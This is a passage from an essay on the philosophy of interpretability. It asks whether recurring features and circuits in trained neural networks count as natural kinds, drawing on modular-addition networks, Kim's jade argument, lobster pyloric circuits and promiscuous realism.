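Divergence can also count against a particular way of classifying features without counting against natural kinds in general. Chemists stopped regarding "phlogisticated air" as a kind without concluding that there are no chemical kinds. According to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, the rival definitions of "feature" reflect real disagreement about the right level of analysis. If two autoencoders trained on the same model find different directions, this is evidence against treating single autoencoder directions as kinds. The subspace those directions span recurs much more reliably and may be a better candidate.

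### Agreement at a higher level

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues reject step 3 for modular addition. They write that their results "restore the possibility that the universality hypothesis is true", because the clock and the pizza no longer count as a counterexample. They are careful to claim only a possibility. Even if they are right about the clock and the pizza, removing one counterexample does not confirm the hypothesis, and the differences between S5 networks remain.

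Defenders of universality can usually avoid a counterexample by describing the networks more abstractly. The philosopher W. V. Quine pointed out that any coherent principle of classification picks out a set of things, so a shared description is easy to find. There is also no agreed limit on how abstract a description of a mechanism may be. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* notes that interpretability researchers do not yet share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description".

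A description shared by different networks is informative only if it predicts something that accuracy does not and could have been false of an equally accurate network. The description of simple neurons in modular-addition networks meets this standard. For addition modulo 59, a unit's pre-activations form a table of 3,481 values, one for each input pair. The description reduces this table to four numbers: a size, a frequency and two phases.

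Some of that reduction follows from the architecture. In networks that add or concatenate their embeddings, and in transformers with constant attention, nothing before the first ReLU layer can multiply the inputs, so every pre-activation in that layer is a term in *a* plus a term in *b*, whatever training does. Training makes each term a single wave. A transformer with ordinary attention could have multiplied the inputs, so it is also informative that the terms are mostly added.

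Another informative prediction is that the number of frequencies grows with the logarithm of the modulus. A sufficiently large network could get every sum right by memorising them all, and it would not need to follow this rule.

A harder case is the class of shapes that, according to Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, all their architectures use. The class contains the disc and the torus but excludes the clock's circle, so it is not trivial. The disc merges some inputs that the torus keeps apart, so whether one should project a finding from the disc to the torus depends on the finding. Philosophers have discussed a similar problem at length.

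### Multiple realization and jade

In 1967 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued against the view that pain is a particular state of the brain. If the view were true, mammals, reptiles and octopuses would all have to be in the same physical state whenever they are in pain, and no creature incapable of pain could be in that state. Putnam thought it very unlikely that such a state exists. If none does, pain is multiply realizable, meaning that different physical states can play its role in different creatures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* also gives electronic states in computers and states of green slime in extraterrestrials as examples.

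One could try to save the old view by saying that pain is "this human state or that reptile state or that octopus state". In 1974 Jerry Fodor objected that a list of unlike things joined by "or" is not a kind, and he concluded that psychology has kinds of its own that physics cannot replace.

If Fodor is right, a defender of natural kinds can accept that networks have different circuits. "Adding numbers by combining waves of a few frequencies" could be a kind that the clock and the pizza both realize. Differences between their circuits would then be no more of a problem than differences between human and octopus brains.

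Kim replies that a kind with unlike realizers does not project. His example is jade, a name that covers two minerals with different structures, jadeite and nephrite. Suppose people have examined millions of pieces of jade and all were green. This seems to be strong evidence that all jade is green. If they then discover that every piece was jadeite, they have excellent evidence that jadeite is green but none about nephrite, because "jade is green" combines two claims and they have tested only one.

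Kim adds that if we could legitimately project across any list, evidence would be far too easy to get. Every green emerald is also an example of "All things that are emeralds or ravens are green". If green emeralds confirmed that generalisation, they would also confirm that all ravens are green, because that claim follows from the generalisation.

The "or" in "African emeralds or other emeralds" is harmless, because the two groups are alike in the relevant respects. The problem arises only if the realizers differ in whatever explains the finding. Kim thinks that pain is like jade. On his view, if random sharp pains cause anxiety in humans, they do so because of how human brains are wired, and we should not expect the same of Martians with different wiring. There would then be a theory of human pain and a theory of Martian pain, but no single science of pain. McClamrock disagrees in *Emergence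 Unscathed*, defending the standard view that multiply realized kinds can be proper scientific kinds.

We can apply Kim's test to the clock and the pizza using their formulas. Suppose a clock network and a pizza network both use frequencies 17, 3 and 44 modulo 59, with equal weights.

| Finding | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers equally far above and below the right one get equal scores | Yes | Yes |
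| Distance from the right answer to the closest rival when *a* = *b* | 20 | 20 |
| Distance from the right answer to the closest rival when *a* and *b* differ by 10 | 20 | 7 |

Both networks score an answer *c* by adding up waves cos *w*(*a*+*b*−*c*), which are symmetrical around the right answer. This explains the first row, and a researcher who found the symmetry in a clock network could safely expect it in a pizza network. The symmetry is also informative, because a network that had memorised the sums could be accurate without it.

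The clock network gives its three waves the same weight for every input pair, so the highest-scoring wrong answers are always 20 away from the correct one. The pizza network multiplies each wave by a factor that depends on the difference between the inputs. When the inputs differ by 10, the factors are 0.93 for frequency 17, 0.03 for frequency 3 and 0.13 for frequency 44. Frequency 17 then dominates, and the highest-scoring wrong answers are 7 away, because those are nearest to the correct answer on its circle. A researcher who had studied only clock networks would wrongly predict that they are 20 away.

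Findings that depend only on the waves should therefore carry over from one kind of network to the other, as findings about African emeralds carry over to other emeralds. Findings that depend on how a network computes the waves may not, just as findings about jadeite may not hold for nephrite. Kim's objection limits what we can infer from higher-level kinds in networks, but it does not rule them out. Before projecting a finding, a researcher has to know which part of the mechanism produces it.

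### A precedent from lobsters

Neuroscientists have met a similar problem. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) studied a small circuit in the lobster's nervous system that produces the pyloric rhythm, in which three types of neuron fire in a fixed order. They simulated 20,250,000 versions of a simplified circuit with one model neuron of each type and seven synapses (connections between neurons). They used 150 combinations of model neurons and gave each synapse one of five or six strengths, from zero to nearly the maximum.

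To decide which circuits worked, they recorded the rhythm in 99 lobsters and measured 15 features of it, such as the length of each burst of firing.

| Simulated circuits | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All | 20,250,000 | 100% |
| Neurons fire in the right order | 4,047,375 | 20% |
| All 15 features also within the lobsters' range | 452,516 | 2.2% |

The 452,516 successful circuits included all 150 combinations of neurons. Six of the seven synapses could have any of the tested strengths. In one pair of circuits with very similar rhythms, every property that Prinz and colleagues chose to display differed by at least a factor of three. Even among circuits that matched a chosen rhythm to within 10% on all 15 features, most synapses covered their full range.

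Some properties of the successful circuits were constrained. The synapse from the second neuron in the sequence to the third was stronger than 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1% of them, although the tested values went up to 100. This synapse is also weak in real lobsters. The speed of the rhythm depended largely on which version of the pacemaker neuron the circuit contained. A neuroscientist could therefore project these two findings from one successful circuit to others, but not the strength of most synapses.

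Prinz and colleagues suggested that the nervous system might regulate the performance of the whole network more tightly than the properties of single neurons and synapses. They did not conclude that the circuit was an arbitrary collection of parts. They predicted that animals would differ less in their rhythms than in the underlying parameters, and that a change in one parameter could compensate for a change in another. They also criticised averaging over animals, because it treats differences between animals as noise when they may be an essential feature of the nervous system. The same criticism applies to averaging over seeds, as in the mean score of the BERT runs on subject-object swaps.

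This precedent is closer to two pizza networks with different weights than to networks with different algorithms. All the simulated circuits had the same three types of neuron and the same possible connections, although some had synapses of strength zero. The simulation also shows which circuits could work, but not how often a growing lobster would develop each one. Training artificial networks from many seeds, by contrast, shows which solutions they actually reach.

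Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, re-examined the conclusion in light of their own experiments and models, and discussed whether a database of simulated circuits can adequately answer such a question. Part of the answer has to come from experiments. Grashow, Brookings and Marder (2010), in *Compensation for Variable Intrinsic Neuronal Excitability by Circuit-Synaptic Interactions*, tested how far synapses and the neurons' own properties can combine to produce a target activity.

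### Several solutions as several kinds

Diamond and graphite are both carbon, but chemists don't conclude from their differences that either form is an accident. If training has several attractors, each can be a natural kind in the same way. This is the hope behind the "periodic table" that Chughtai and colleagues and Olah and colleagues imagined.

In the interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah also says that the same features and circuits form in networks with different data and architectures, much as animals have similar anatomies. But animals share much of their anatomy because they share ancestors. The 100 BERT runs share an ancestor too, the pretrained model, so what they have in common may be inherited. Networks trained from separate random starts have no common ancestor, so features that recur in them are better evidence that the task itself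 favours those features.

Olah and colleagues also consider the opposite case, in which every species has cells with completely different parts and biologists might study only a few important species. They write that there might also be worlds between these extremes, where some lessons transfer between models and researchers have to learn others from scratch. The results on S5 and BERT fit this middle case.

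The length of a list of kinds is a poor measure of its usefulness, although a longer list is less useful and at some point every network would be its own kind. Chemists accept a vast number of compounds as kinds because we can predict a great deal about a compound nobody has made yet from a small number of elements and some rules for combining them. Similarly, training on modular addition seems to reach a different set of frequencies nearly every time, yet one formula covers all of them. Given the frequencies and their weights, we can calculate which wrong answer comes closest, as in the example with frequencies 17, 3 and 44.

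A list is too long if each new entry takes a new study to find and gives no information about the next. The unmatched autoencoder features nearly form such a list, since no known rule predicts which features the next autoencoder will find.

A short list of kinds can also fail to support the natural-kind reading, if knowing a network's kind doesn't help us predict much else about it. For example, the two basins among the BERT runs account for less than a third of the variance in accuracy on misleading sentences. The two algorithms for tracking permutations fit the reading better, since knowing which one a model uses helps predict, for instance, how it will fail on long sequences.

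Essentialists would also want sharp boundaries between kinds, and the clock and the pizza probably don't have them, since the networks' scores show no obvious gap. Boyd's account allows blurred boundaries as long as most networks lie close to one cluster or another. If the networks were spread evenly, it would be better to describe them as one kind with a variable property, such as the gap between a unit's two phases, than as two kinds.

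### Features as useful descriptions

An instrumentalist avoids the dispute by treating features as tools. On this view, "this unit detects curves" is a good description if it helps people predict or change what a network does. It makes no claim about the structure of the world, so it is not a problem if another network needs a different description.

This attitude is common in practice. Olah and colleagues observed that researchers often judge interpretability methods by whether they are useful, and less often by whether they produce true statements. Among philosophers, conventionalists have the most similar view. They think that people's interests determine all classifications, including scientific ones.

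Some interpretability researchers cannot accept this. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), explaining a network through its features usually means claiming that it contains representations. In the philosophical sense, a representation is an internal component whose function is to encode information about something outside the system and so to drive suitable behaviour. The claim that a network contains a particular representation can be convenient but false. For instance, a language model might represent facts about causes in the world or only patterns in how words occur together, and we would expect it to behave differently in new situations depending on which it represents.

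The instrumentalist's own standard also gives us reason to think some descriptions are true. Olah and colleagues wrote that a person who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change if someone edits its weights. A description that passes many such tests has got something right about the network. Instrumentalists then need to explain why it works, and why one description carries over to other networks while an equally convenient one does not. A realist can answer that the networks share a mechanism in the first case but not in the second.

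Instrumentalism does not make divergence harmless either. Mahale's circuits often led to conflicting regulatory statements about the same model, and telling a regulator that each statement was a useful description for somebody does not help.

The philosopher John Dupré's promiscuous realism is a middle position between these extremes. On his view, the world has many real divisions that cut across one another, and our interests determine which we use. Cooks and botanists sort lilies differently, and neither is wrong. Similarly, one can sort S5 networks by the representations they use or by whether their circuits are complete. Both groupings are real, and each predicts something the other does not.

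Promiscuous realism does not allow every grouping, and disagreement between two descriptions can still reveal a mistake. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* recommends separating real empirical obstacles from artifacts of the method of explanation. By this standard, the disagreement between two autoencoders trained on one model is an artifact, while the differences between S5 networks are real because they remain under the matrix, coset and ρ-set accounts.

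The idea of a natural kind may be temporary. The philosopher Ian Hacking wanted to drop it because he thought philosophers used it for too many different things. Quine expected sciences to stop needing it as they matured. Zoologists, for example, can replace the vague question of how similar two animals are with the question of how recently they had a common ancestor. Interpretability researchers could make a similar replacement by reporting the share of training runs in which a finding holds, for a stated architecture, dataset and training method.
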